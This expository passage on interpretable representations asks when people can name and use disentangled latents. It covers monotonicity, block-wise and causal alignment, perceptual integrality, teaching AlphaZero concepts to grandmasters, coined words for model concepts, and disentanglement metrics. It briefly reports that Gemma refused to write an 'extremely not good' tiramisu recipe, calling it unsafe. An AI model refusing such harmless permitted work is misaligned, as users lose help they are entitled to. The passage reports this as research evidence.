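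### A scrambled scale

Consider objects in five sizes and a latent that encodes them like this:

| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Only size affects the latent, so it meets D1. The latent also keeps all the information about size, which is $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, if the five sizes are equally common. A computer with the table could therefore recover every size without error.

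A person turning the size knob up would see the latent go up by 2, down by 4, up by 3 and down by 2. The rank correlation between size and latent is −0.3. (The differences in rank are −2, −3, 2, 0 and 3, their squares add up to 26, and $1-6\times26/(5\times24)=-0.3$.) Someone who assumed that a higher number meant a bigger object would be wrong for six of the ten pairs of sizes. All 120 ways of assigning these five codes to the five sizes meet D1 and keep the 2.32 bits, but only two, the rising one and the falling one, meet D2.

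Marconato and colleagues describe the extreme version for a continuous factor, where all the values along its line are arbitrarily shuffled. Training doesn't necessarily prevent this kind of shuffling, because a flexible enough network can undo it when making predictions.

With only five sizes, a person could memorise the table. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) proposes a definition of interpretability that would accept this. Suppose a model computes an answer from some features of an object. A user can translate the model's answer into their own terms, or translate the features first and work out the answer themselves. If the results agree for every input, the model is interpretable for that user. The translation has to be sound, meaning it applies each of the user's words to the right objects. For example, translating "red" as the Latin "rubrum"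 is sound, but translating it as "unum" ("one") is not. The five-row table is also sound, because each code matches the objects of exactly one size.

Barbiero and colleagues accept that their definition makes any function interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and user, but they add that many users will not find it easy. D2 in effect limits how complicated the translation can be. A person has to learn one direction for a monotonic latent but one table row per value for a shuffled latent, which is manageable for five values but not for a thousand. Marconato and colleagues call monotonicity a conservative guarantee. It is best read as a condition that makes names easy to transfer, and some latents that fail it will still be usable with a short table.

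### Concepts without an order

D2 compares larger values of a concept with smaller ones, but shapes have no such order. Someone could number the square 1, the ellipse 2 and the heart 3 and test the latent against those numbers, but a different numbering would be just as good. If the latent has a different average for each shape, its average will always rise under some numbering. So if D2 uses one fixed numbering, the result depends on an arbitrary choice, and if it allows any numbering, it excludes only latents that give two shapes the same average.

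Scrambling the codes does little harm when they stand for categories, because it seems enough that each category has its own recognisable value. If the codes 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2 stood for five kinds of fruit, a person would learn five pairings, as with any list of names. They would have no reason to expect fruit number 4 to lie between numbers 3 and 5.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* deals with the problem by giving a score to each word. In it, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) suppose that a person can judge how well a word applies to an object, so that an apple might be round to a degree of 0.9. The meaning of a word for that person is the set of changes that make the word apply more:

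$$\mathfrak{G}_w=\{\mathfrak{g}: c_w(z)<c_w(\mathfrak{g}.z)\ \text{for all } z\}$$

Here $c_w(z)$ is the person's score for the word $w$ on object $z$, and $\mathfrak{g}.z$ is the object after the change. The model shares the meaning if each of these changes also raises the model's score for the word. The score can rise by any amount, since its units are a convention. Objects can be scored on how "heart-shaped" they are even though shape as a whole has no order.

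This condition is stricter than D2 about direction. D2 accepts a latent that falls as size increases, but this condition requires the model's score to move in the same direction as the person's. It also catches mixing, which D1 is meant to detect. Suppose we enlarge an object by 1 and darken it by 2. The mixed latent from the size and brightness example falls by 0.71 even though the object is bigger, so it does not mean "size".

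### Concepts that need several latents

D1 excludes some representations that people can read quite well. A network might represent shape with a one-hot code, which has one latent for each of three categories and exactly one latent on at a time. It might also encode position as a distance and an angle. Marconato and colleagues cover these cases with block-wise alignment, in which the person matches groups of concepts with groups of latents.

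Concepts may mix within a group, but still not between groups. The block version of D2 replaces monotonicity with two requirements. On average, the map from a group of concepts to its group of latents must be invertible, so that different settings of the concepts give different settings of the latents. The map must also be simulatable, meaning that the person can anticipate how changing the concepts will change the latents.

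Suppose one latent encodes the sum of an object's horizontal and vertical positions, and another encodes the difference. When someone moves the object to the right, both latents rise. When they move it up, the first rises and the second falls. After a few moves, the person can see that the two latents together give position along diagonal axes. This is mathematically the same mixing that made the latents for size and brightness hard to interpret. It is less of a problem here because people already think of position as one thing with two coordinates, and they have no such combined concept for size and brightness.

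The same treatment can help with the cosine and sine latents that β-VAE learned for rotation, because together they determine which way a heart is facing.

An invertible map can still be hard for a person to follow. Marconato and colleagues mention conformal maps, which can keep all the information about position and preserve angles locally, but can bend straight lines into curves. They also warn against putting unrelated concepts, such as the shape of a nose and the colour of the sky, in the same group.

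The extension loses some precision. If every readable latent goes into one large group, D1 holds automatically as long as no unnamed factor gets in, and the only remaining test is whether a person can follow the map. Marconato and colleagues say it isn't clear in advance which maps a person can follow, because that depends on the person's knowledge and mental limits. In the preprint of their paper, they call the compatibility of concepts a psychological issue and suggest assessing simulatability with user studies. They did not run any, so they define what a readable latent would be but don't show that people can read one.

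### Concepts that affect one another

Some concepts cannot change separately because one causes the other. For example, heating a metal bar also changes its colour. If a person turns the temperature knob, the latents for temperature and colour should both move, and the person would be suspicious of a "temperature" latent that moved while the "colour" latent did not.

Marconato and colleagues show that block-wise alignment already provides for this. In their example, the first and third latents encode a bar's temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the second encodes its colour. Heating the bar changes all three latents. Painting it changes only the second, and if the paint then keeps the colour fixed, heating the bar changes only the first and third. A person who only heated the unpainted bar couldn't tell the temperature latents from the colour latent, so name transfer needs both kinds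 of intervention. Marconato and colleagues add that not too many factors should change at a time.

In all these cases, the person changes the world and watches how the machine responds. A person giving advice often changes the machine instead. For example, they tell it to assume that the bar is hotter, which means setting the temperature latent directly, and expect it to work out the consequences. This fails if nothing inside the machine links temperature to colour, even when both latents are aligned with their concepts. Heating a real bar from 600 to 1,000 degrees changes both latents because the photograph changes, but setting the temperature latent to 1,000 leaves the colour latent at dark red.

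To exclude this, Marconato and colleagues add a consistency requirement, which they call an aligned causal abstraction. Let $\beta$ be the map that translates concepts into latents, and let $m_J$ be the translation of the concept values $h_I$. For every possible intervention, the following must hold:

$$\beta_*\big(p(H\mid do(H_I\leftarrow h_I))\big)=p(M\mid do(M_J\leftarrow m_J))$$

The left-hand side comes from working out the intervention's consequences among the person's concepts, then translating them into latents. The right-hand side comes from translating the intervention first, then working out its consequences inside the machine. For the metal bar, the left-hand side gives 1,000 degrees and orange, but the right-hand side gives 1,000 degrees and dark red, so the requirement is not met.

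Many ordinary networks would fail this requirement. A VAE's encoder computes its latents in parallel from the image, so setting one doesn't change the others. Someone who only reads the latents of photographs won't notice, but someone who edits them to ask "what if" questions may get combinations that their own understanding of metal rules out. Checking this requirement is harder than checking D1 and D2 because it takes a causal model of the machine's variables as well as the person's. Marconato and colleagues suggest that researchers can find the machine's causal model from data.

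### Whether alignment is enough

People may fail to understand an explanation even when it is built from aligned latents. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that a person may be inattentive, confused or given too much information, and they consider the presentation of an explanation about as important as its content. For example, a model with 500 perfectly aligned latents would overwhelm anyone who had to read all of them to understand one decision.

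In the Standard Interpretable Model, Barbiero and colleagues make part of this a formal requirement. A model may combine concepts only in ways its user can reason about, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions even if every condition is a familiar word. They also require the concepts alone to determine the output. If a model calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the picture's background should not change the answer.

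Better presentation cannot solve the problem behind that last requirement. A latent called "round" can align perfectly with a person's concept of roundness even though the model's decision depends mostly on the background. Marconato and colleagues point out that concepts extracted from a network after training may similarly match the person's concepts but misrepresent what the network computes, or represent it accurately but match nothing in the person's vocabulary. Alignment is a good criterion for whether a name fits a latent, but showing that the named latents explain the model's behaviour requires separate evidence.

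### Whether people can do without it

Perfect alignment is probably not necessary either. Marconato and colleagues argue that small differences in meaning seldom disrupt communication, citing evidence that people often communicate successfully without fully agreeing on what their words mean. Suppose a latent equals size plus one tenth of brightness, with both again running from −2 to 2. Brightness can change the latent's value by at most 0.4, while size can change it by up to 4. How much misalignment is acceptable depends on the application. Calling this latent "size" would be safe for sorting objects into large and small, but not for measuring them precisely.

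Alignment may also be needed only for the values that come up. A model that classifies apples as ripe or unripe has to match its user's concept of red, but not of blue. Barbiero and colleagues likewise treat interpretability as a matter of degree, so a function is partly interpretable if its results match the user's for only some inputs.

Partial alignment is risky when the inputs change. On the scrambled scale, a person who has seen only sizes 1 and 2 will notice the latent rise from 3 to 5 and reasonably conclude that it rises with size. Their name for the latent will be correct for every object they have seen, but the first object of size 3 will give a reading of 1, and they will take it for the smallest so far.

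Checking every case is rarely possible. Even a 10-by-10 grid of black or white pixels can form $2^{100}$ pictures, or about $10^{30}$. Barbiero and colleagues show that checking becomes easier when a small set of concepts contains everything that matters for the answer, because a person can then check combinations of concepts instead of pictures. Alignment also makes it easier to match latents to concepts. Marconato and colleagues estimate that aligned latents need only one intervention per concept, while other latents might need up to $2^{10}=1{,}024$ labelled examples for ten yes-or-no concepts.

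### Vocabularies that are incomplete or change

The account so far takes the person's concepts as given, but alignment can be perfect for a vocabulary that leaves out something important. Kambhampati and colleagues expected most vocabularies to be incomplete. One of their group's systems explains why it chose a plan other than the one its user expected. When it cannot find an explanation in the user's concepts, it infers that a concept may be missing. Sometimes the user can supply the missing concept. If a system outperforms people, the user may not have the concept, and Kambhampati and colleagues suggest teaching it with methods from tutoring software.

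*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to look for missing concepts. An unobserved concept can create relations between known concepts that the existing vocabulary can't make consistent, and the paper calls this contradiction frustration. As a rough illustration, an orchard might have two varieties of apple, one that gets redder as it grows and another that gets greener. Someone with words for size and colour but not variety would seem to see the relation between size and colour change for no reason. Parisini and colleagues report detecting frustration in the representations of large pretrained models, on both language and vision tasks. Adding the missing concept to an interpretable model changed its representations of the other concepts to match human reasoning better. This suggests that whether a latent matches "size" or "colour" can depend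 on which other concepts the model and the person have.

People's concepts can also change while they use a system. In *What Do You Mean?*, Habibi, Ha and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in which a total of 36 participants discussed the meanings of words with a conversational AI agent. In one scenario, participants had to suggest a good activity for a friend's last day in San Francisco. The agent first linked "good" with "thrilling". It then mentioned that the friend was a keen amateur baker and that a local bakery was offering a sourdough class, which was not thrilling. Participants often revised what they meant by "good" in response to the agent's suggestions, especially when it brought in social context such as the friend's interest in baking.

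The study involved no latents, and the researchers designed the scenario to create a conflict. "Good" is also an unusually flexible word, and a person's idea of size is unlikely to change much over a conversation. But people also want names for latents that track things like a friendly face or a risky loan, where meanings depend more on context. A name that fitted such a latent when the person first adjusted it may need checking again later.

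## Disentangled factors that people still cannot read

A latent can follow one real factor, rise steadily as that factor rises, and still be hard for a person to name. Size is an easy concept, but the scrambled scale was hard to read because of how the latent encoded it. Other latents encode their factor well but are hard to read because of the factor itself or how people perceive it.

### Factors that a person has no concept for

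Suppose a latent tracks one of the chemical processes that ripen an apple. A shopper looks at apples of a red variety, sees the latent rise as they go from green to red, and calls it "redness". The name fails for a ripe apple of a variety that stays green, where the latent is high, and for an unripe apple painted red, where it is low.

Marconato and colleagues note that the biology of an apple's ripening is so opaque that people had to develop a science to describe it. They argue that redness does not cause the apple's appearance, but that people understand it easily because it has been useful in evolution and culture. The claim about causation seems too strong, since painting an apple changes how it looks, but the contrast between ripening and redness does not depend on it. A method that gets closer to the underlying causes may produce factors that a shopper is less likely to recognise.

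If a latent tracks a difference between wavelengths that a colour-blind person can't see, all the apples in its traversal look the same to them. Explaining the latent doesn't make the difference visible, but someone else can correctly tell them that high values mean red. They can then use the latent to learn which apples are red, though they can't check the label themselves.

The easiest obstacle to remove is a missing definition, because only the description of the latent has to change. A patient may not know the doctor's word "intraepithelial", which means inside the layer of cells that covers a surface of the body. But the patient does know what cells and surfaces are, so an explanation of a tissue sample could say that the abnormal cells have not grown below the surface layer.

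People can also misunderstand labels that use familiar words. Marconato and colleagues point out that concept labels usually come from existing collections rather than from the person who will read the explanation. That person may use the same word in a conflicting sense and, because the word is familiar, will have no reason to ask for a definition.

### Factors that people see as one

A drawing program can set a coloured patch's brightness and saturation (how vivid the colour is) separately. A network could learn one latent for each and score perfectly on a measure of disentanglement. But a person looking at the patch sees one colour, and may struggle to say whether it has become darker or less vivid.

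Psychologists call dimensions integral when people perceive them together and separable when people can easily attend to one alone. *Stereotypical Processing of Emotional Faces* gives hue and saturation as an integral pair, and shape and colour as a separable one.

The usual test is the Garner task, which *The processing of facial identity and expression is interactive* describes. In a version with coloured patches, people would sort the patches into light and dark as fast as they can, under three conditions:

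- Saturation stays the same throughout (control).
- Saturation varies independently of brightness (orthogonal).
- Saturation varies with brightness, so that, for example, every light patch is also vivid (correlated).

If people perceived brightness separately, variation in saturation would not affect their sorting. Garner interference is the extra time they take, or the extra errors they make, in the orthogonal condition.

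*Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions* cites experiments, including Garner and Felfoldy's from 1970, in which integral dimensions tend to interfere with each other when people have to ignore one of them, and tend to help when they vary together. Separable dimensions typically show neither effect. People also learn less efficiently which attribute matters when the dimensions are integral. This is a problem for name transfer, because matching a latent to a word means picking out the one attribute that the latent follows.

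People also judge similarity differently for separable and integral dimensions. Suppose two patches differ by 3 units of brightness and 4 units of saturation. For separable dimensions, people's judgements fit a city-block distance, which adds the two differences to give 7. For integral dimensions, they fit a Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the patches, which is 5.

If the same patches are described by 45-degree mixtures of brightness and saturation, the differences become 4.95 and 0.71. The city-block distance drops to 5.66, but the Euclidean distance is still 5. Similarity judgements that follow Euclidean distance therefore give no reason to prefer brightness and saturation to mixtures of the two. Independent Gaussian latents had the same symmetry, which is why the right axes could not be identified from their distribution.

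People may still be able to learn to read brightness. *Stereotypical Processing of Emotional Faces* describes integral dimensions as hard to separate without mental effort, and effort can get easier with practice. *REFRESH*, which presents a model of how people judge similarity and form categories, discusses an experiment that trained people on saturation, brightness, or both. Training made them better at telling the colours apart, apparently more so when it used only one dimension. But the experiment did not include a Garner task, so it is weak evidence that people learned to perceive brightness and saturation separately.

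A designer could also show both latents at once, as a marker on a colour chart, so that readers can call the pair "colour" and don't have to separate them. This is enough for someone who wants to know what the patch looks like, but not for someone who wants to know which latent changed the model's answer.

### Factors whose effects vanish or repeat

Waves give a case where the words are familiar and the trouble comes from the mathematics. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, built a dataset of curves, each with 64 points, by adding a wave to a straight line:

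$$x_t=z_1t+z_2+z_3\sin(z_4t+z_5)$$

The five numbers are the line's slope and intercept and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. A generator that takes exactly these numbers as its latents is perfectly disentangled.

When the amplitude $z_3$ is zero, the sine term disappears, and changing the frequency $z_4$ does not change the curve. Ross and colleagues drew the amplitude from an exponential distribution with mean 1, so about 9.5% of the curves have an amplitude below 0.1. Changing the frequency of such a curve moves each point by at most 0.2, while the intercept has a standard deviation of 1. Someone who varied only the frequency of one of these curves could reasonably conclude that the latent was unused.

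Phase can be misleading as well as invisible. At zero frequency the formula becomes $z_1t+z_2+z_3\sin z_5$, a straight line, and changing the phase moves the line up or down, just as changing the intercept does. At a higher frequency, changing the phase slides the wave sideways. A person could therefore call the same latent "height" after seeing a traversal at zero frequency and "horizontal shift" after seeing one at a higher frequency.

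(An encoder can't reproduce this case exactly. It receives only the finished curve, and a curve with zero amplitude contains no information about frequency. The problem arises when people go from latents to data, as they do in a traversal.)

Letting people change several latents together is a fairly good remedy for this difficulty. Ross and colleagues favour showing latents jointly, citing a theory of learning in which interacting parts are harder to understand when explained separately. A radio's tuning knob does nothing audible when the volume is at zero, but people still learn what it does because they can turn the volume up. Similarly, a person who has found the amplitude control can turn it up to learn what the frequency control does. With many interacting latents, though, they would have to try many combinations to find the one that mattered.

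Phase also repeats, running from 0 to $2\pi$ (about 6.28) and then starting again. The values 0.1 and 6.2 are near opposite ends of this range but only 0.18 apart around the circle. Ross and colleagues found that curves with phases near 0 and near $2\pi$ were almost indistinguishable, and that the same was true of rotation in dSprites. This will confuse a person who expects very different numbers to mean very different pictures.

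A latent equal to phase meets both of Marconato and colleagues' conditions for alignment. The monotonicity condition does not detect the problem because it is defined for values along a line, but the visible effect of phase is circular.

Showing the latent as a dial instead of a slider would help, because the two ends of its range would meet. People already know from clocks that 23:59 is close to 00:01. A dial can't help with the square in dSprites, because each picture of it fits four different rotations. This doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know how the square looks, but nobody can tell from the picture which of the four rotations the program used.

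### Axes that a person did not expect

An object 3 units to the right of the centre and 4 units above it is also 5 units from the centre, at an angle of about 53 degrees from the horizontal. Either pair of numbers gives its position. A network with one latent for distance and another for angle is disentangled if the generative factors are distance and angle, but entangled if they are horizontal and vertical position.

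It may be impossible to tell from the images which description is right. If an object's horizontal and vertical positions are independent and each follows the same bell curve around the centre, its distance from the centre and its angle are independent too. A program could draw the same collection of pictures using either pair.

People can still strongly prefer one set of latents. Suppose someone expects horizontal and vertical latents, but the network uses distance and angle. When they move the object one unit to the right, the distance rises from 5 to 5.66 and the angle falls from 53 to 45 degrees. Because both latents change, they may conclude that the network has mixed up the factors. A radar operator, who is used to distances and bearings, would find the same latents natural.

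Under block-wise alignment, a person can correctly name the two latents together "position", but may still have to calculate to use them. Suppose they want to check whether the object is more than 3 units to the right of the centre. If one latent is the horizontal position, they only have to compare its value with 3. If the latents are distance $r$ and angle $\theta$, they have to work out whether $r\cos\theta>3$. Polar latents also have both of the wave's problems, because the angle has no effect when the object is at the centre, and 359 degrees is next to 1 degree.

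Software can do this conversion and put a dot on a map, so the reader never has to deal with the angle. This is probably the best solution for position, because the conversion is exact and the formula is well known. It is less helpful for the latents of a face, where a designer may not know which axes readers expect, or whether they all expect the same ones.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

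Conversions and definitions work when readers already have suitable concepts, but readers who lack them may be able to learn new ones. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activations. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it searches through possible continuations and prefers one of them. The researchers compared the activations along the preferred continuation, $z_t^+$, with those along an inferior one, $z_t^-$. They then looked for a vector $v$ that satisfied

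$$\min\|v\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v^\top z_t^+\ge v^\top z_t^-\ \text{ at every step } t$$

The constraint requires the concept to be at least as strongly present in the plan AlphaZero chooses as in the alternative. The optimisation minimises the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, which favours vectors with few non-zero entries. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

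Most of the resulting vectors were not useful for teaching. For each concept, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final version about positions involving that concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. A second filter kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder. Fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both filters.

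Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in three phases. Each first attempted puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions. Finally they attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
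|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If scores change by whole puzzles, eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported error. The result is still encouraging, but much less certain.

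The study also had no group that took both tests without seeing the solutions in between. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it less likely for players who routinely search for surprising ideas. They describe the study as a proof of concept, which seems right.

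One puzzle illustrates what the players had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster's score on puzzles for this concept improved from 0 to 2 out of 4.

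The players never received a name for the concept. Schut and colleagues tried to describe it as provoking weaknesses and improving piece placement, but conceded that it may not be clear what the concept's puzzles have in common. The grandmaster had apparently learned to use part of a concept that nobody could state. That is real understanding, but it doesn't give the grandmaster a label for explaining AlphaZero's play to someone else.

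The result is also weak evidence about ordinary people. Schut and colleagues chose champions because they expected that only players at the frontier of human chess knowledge could grasp concepts beyond it. AlphaZero's concepts were directions across many activations, chosen partly for being teachable. The study is therefore evidence that people can learn some machine concepts, but not that they can learn whatever a disentangled latent tracks.

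### Coining words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues remark that a truly new concept may need a new term. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) make this their main proposal in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and argue that people should coin words for machine concepts instead of borrowing the nearest human words.

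One reason to coin a word for a model's concept is that a familiar word can mislead. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a language model, later known as the "sentiment neuron", that tracked sentiment fairly well. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept something like "sentiment-M", to remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. The shopper who called the ripening latent "redness" would have done better with a made-up word, which would have left open what happens with green varieties.

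They also argue that a good word can't be too exact or too broad. A word for the precise arrangement of chairs around one table would almost never be useful, and a word like "thing" conveys almost no information. A word at the right level can be combined with others, so someone could ask for a short answer that is still good in the machine's sense.

One objection to coining new words is that people can describe a new concept with a longer phrase. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible for any concept, but compare it to describing a house every time instead of saying "house". Their comparison is convincing for a concept that comes up every day, but a longer phrase is probably better for a latent that someone reads once, since a new word would need the same explanation anyway.

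Another objection is that models will come to share human concepts as they get larger. Hewitt and colleagues reply that systems that outperform people are likely to widen the gap between human and model concepts, and the chess study gives this some support. They also admit that a word only lets people refer to a concept. To understand it, people still need the concept to be close enough to what they already know.

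The researchers tested the idea by adding new words to Gemma, a language model from Google. They trained only the list of numbers that represents each new word, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and left the rest of the model unchanged. One new word stood for keeping to a requested length. None of Gemma's answers to the test instructions met the length requirement without this word, but many did when it was included.

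Hewitt and colleagues tested another new word, which stood for variety, by asking Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within ten attempts 69% of the time. Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 attempts. The new word made its guesses much more varied. But both of these words convey a human concept to the model, while someone trying to read a latent needs to understand the model's concept.

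Only their third word, a version of "good", goes in that direction. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each instruction, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe in rich language when they asked for one that was "extremely good" in this sense, but when they asked for one that was "extremely not good", it refused and wrote that it could not provide unsafe recipes.

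Most people would expect the opposite of a good recipe to be a bad recipe, not a refusal. The refusal makes sense only because Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so the coined word did expose a difference from ordinary "good". But the scores differed only modestly, at 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely good" answers and 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones, and the interpretation came from the researchers' own reading of a few answers. A stronger test would show other people examples of the coined word in use and ask them to predict which new answers Gemma would score highly.

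## Testing whether people can read a representation

Most papers on disentanglement measure success with a formula that compares the latents with the known generative factors, without testing whether people can read them. Such a score would still be useful if it correlated with people's ability to name and use the latents. But researchers designed the usual scores to detect whether latents mix several factors, and a latent can be hard to read for other reasons.

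### Two common scores

Chen, Li and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap, or MIG, in the same paper as β-TCVAE. The mutual information $I(z_j;g_k)$ is the number of bits that latent $z_j$ reveals about factor $g_k$. The entropy $H(g_k)$ is the number of bits it takes to determine the factor completely. For $K$ factors,

$$\mathrm{MIG}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{j(k)};g_k)-\max_{j\neq j(k)}I(z_j;g_k)}{H(g_k)}$$

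where $j(k)$ is the latent that reveals the most about factor $k$. The score is 1 if every factor has one latent that determines it completely and no other latent reveals anything about it.

The scrambled scale gets the maximum score of 1 if no other latent contains information about size. Its latent contains all 2.32 bits, so the gap is 2.32 bits, and dividing by the entropy, which is also 2.32 bits, gives 1. A latent that rises steadily with size gets the same score.

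MIG can also give a perfect score to a representation that mixes factors. Suppose one latent has a different code for each of the 25 combinations of five sizes and five brightnesses, and the only other latent never changes. MIG is 1 because the first latent determines both factors and the other carries no information about either. Conversely, a representation with one latent for temperature in Celsius and another for temperature in Fahrenheit scores 0 for temperature because both latents carry the same information about it, although a person could read both.

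The DCI score, which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018, handles these two cases better. A program predicts each factor from all the latents together, and $R_{kp}$ is the importance of latent $k$ in predicting factor $p$. In *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026), this importance is the absolute weight in a lasso regression, a linear regression that shrinks small weights to zero. Dividing $R_{kp}$ by the latent's total importance for all the factors gives $s_{kp}$, the share that goes to factor $p$. With $P$ factors, the score for latent $k$ is

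$$D_k=1+\frac{1}{\log P}\sum_{p}s_{kp}\log s_{kp}$$

where a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. The score is 1 if all the latent's importance goes to one factor, and 0 if every factor gets an equal share. The disentanglement score $D$ of the whole representation is the average of these scores, in which latents count for more if they contribute more to the predictions.

In the size and brightness example, each mixed latent contributes equally to predicting both factors, so its shares are one half each and $D$ is 0. For the separated latents, $D$ is 1.

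The scores for individual latents can mislead someone deciding which ones to name. Suppose one latent is size plus a tenth of brightness, and the other is brightness alone. Size equals the first latent minus a tenth of the second, so the second latent helps predict both factors. Ignoring the lasso's shrinkage, the pure brightness latent scores 0.56, the mixed one scores 1, and the overall score is 0.77.

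DCI also gives the scrambled latent a perfect disentanglement score. A straight line through its five points fits poorly but has a slope, so the latent contributes a little to predicting size, and it contributes to nothing else. DCI divides that contribution by the latent's total, so the score doesn't reflect how small the contribution is. The problem shows up only in informativeness, a separate part of DCI that measures prediction accuracy, because the line explains just 9% of the variation in size. With decision trees instead of a line, the program can learn the five-row table and predict size perfectly, so informativeness doesn't reveal the problem either.

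### Scores for concept alignment

Marconato and colleagues suggest measuring alignment with the linear version of DCI, counting both how accurate the predictions are and whether each latent predicts only one concept. If a linear regression can recover every concept accurately from its own latent, each latent tracks one concept and rises or falls steadily with it. The scrambled latent fails because a linear regression on it predicts the concept poorly.

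Linear DCI can also reject latents that people could read. For example, if a latent takes the values 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 as size goes from 1 to 5, it always rises with size, but a straight line explains only 58% of its variation.

Marconato and colleagues therefore prefer to measure D1 and D2 separately. For D1, they suggest the interventional robustness score from Suter and colleagues, which estimates EMPIDA from data. EMPIDA is the effect of the other factors on a latent while the latent's own concept stays fixed.

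For D2, one option is a rank correlation between two distances, calculated over many pairs of values $g$ and $g'$ of one concept while the others stay fixed:

$$|g-g'|^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\big\|\mathbb{E}[M\mid do(G_i\leftarrow g)]-\mathbb{E}[M\mid do(G_i\leftarrow g')]\big\|^2$$

This correlation tests whether bigger changes in the concept go with bigger changes in the latents. Over the ten pairs of sizes on the scrambled scale, it is −0.56, correctly indicating that the latent is hard to read. The tenfold latent meets D2 perfectly but scores only 0.71, because it changes far more between sizes 4 and 5 than between sizes 1 and 4. An ordinary rank correlation between size and the latent's average value would be 1 here, so it seems a better test of D2 for a single latent.

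All these scores need examples with known concept values, and D1 also needs interventions or a good substitute. Marconato and colleagues add that no existing score suits concepts that affect one another or that people can read only in groups. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), which tests such scores on simulated data, finds that MIG and DCI need about 500 examples or more to be trustworthy. When one factor partly determines another, a score can also reflect how well a factor can be predicted rather than how disentangled the representation is.

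### Researchers as readers

Researchers often check the scores by looking at traversals, and the two can disagree. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) reports almost perfect scores on the measure from the original β-VAE paper for several models trained on dSprites. When the researchers looked at the traversals, they judged that the models had generally learned only two of the five factors well, and that even those might be entangled. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) reports a milder disagreement for images of galaxies. Two models both had entangled latents in plots against the known factors, but one produced better traversals.

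When the true factors are unknown, researchers still often judge representations by looking at pictures. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) treats pictures of how latents change a face, for example by adding glasses, hats or ties, as key evidence of human interpretability. *A Controllable Appearance Representation for Flexible Transfer and Editing* (2025) labels latents for a material's appearance as hue, gloss, lightness and light direction. These labels look reasonable, but the people judging the pictures had built the models and knew what they hoped to find.

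A program can also measure interpretability without human readers. *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) calculates it with LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributes to a prediction. The resulting scores correlated with disentanglement at between 0.51 and 0.95 across the datasets and models. This is good evidence that the two scores agree, but the study didn't test whether people could understand a latent.

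### Moving sliders to match a picture

Ross and colleagues ran an early direct test with outside participants. Each participant sees a starting picture and a target picture, both from the same generator. Each continuous latent has a slider, and each categorical latent has a row of unlabelled buttons. The starting picture changes as the participant adjusts these controls to try to match the target. Ross and colleagues expected that people could sometimes succeed without understanding the latents, but would be quicker and more reliable if they understood them.

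The screen shows how well the two pictures agree. For dSprites, the disagreement is

$$d(x,x')=\frac{\sum_i|x_i-x'_i|}{\sum_i(|x_i|+|x'_i|)}$$

summed over the pixels $i$, and the participant succeeds once it falls to 0.1. Two copies of the same heart would have to overlap on 90% of their area. For handwritten digits, 75% agreement was enough. Participants could skip a puzzle after 30 seconds of active effort, or 45 seconds for the digits.

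The study used dSprites, MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits) and the curves made from a line and a wave. For dSprites and the curves, participants tried three models, each with five latents. One was an ordinary autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs its input without a VAE's noise or penalty. The others were a VAE and a generator controlled directly by the true factors. MNIST has no known list of factors, so for that dataset Ross and colleagues compared an autoencoder, a VAE, InfoGAN, β-TCVAE and a β-TCVAE that also received the digit labels in training. This last model had ten buttons for the digit as well as its sliders.

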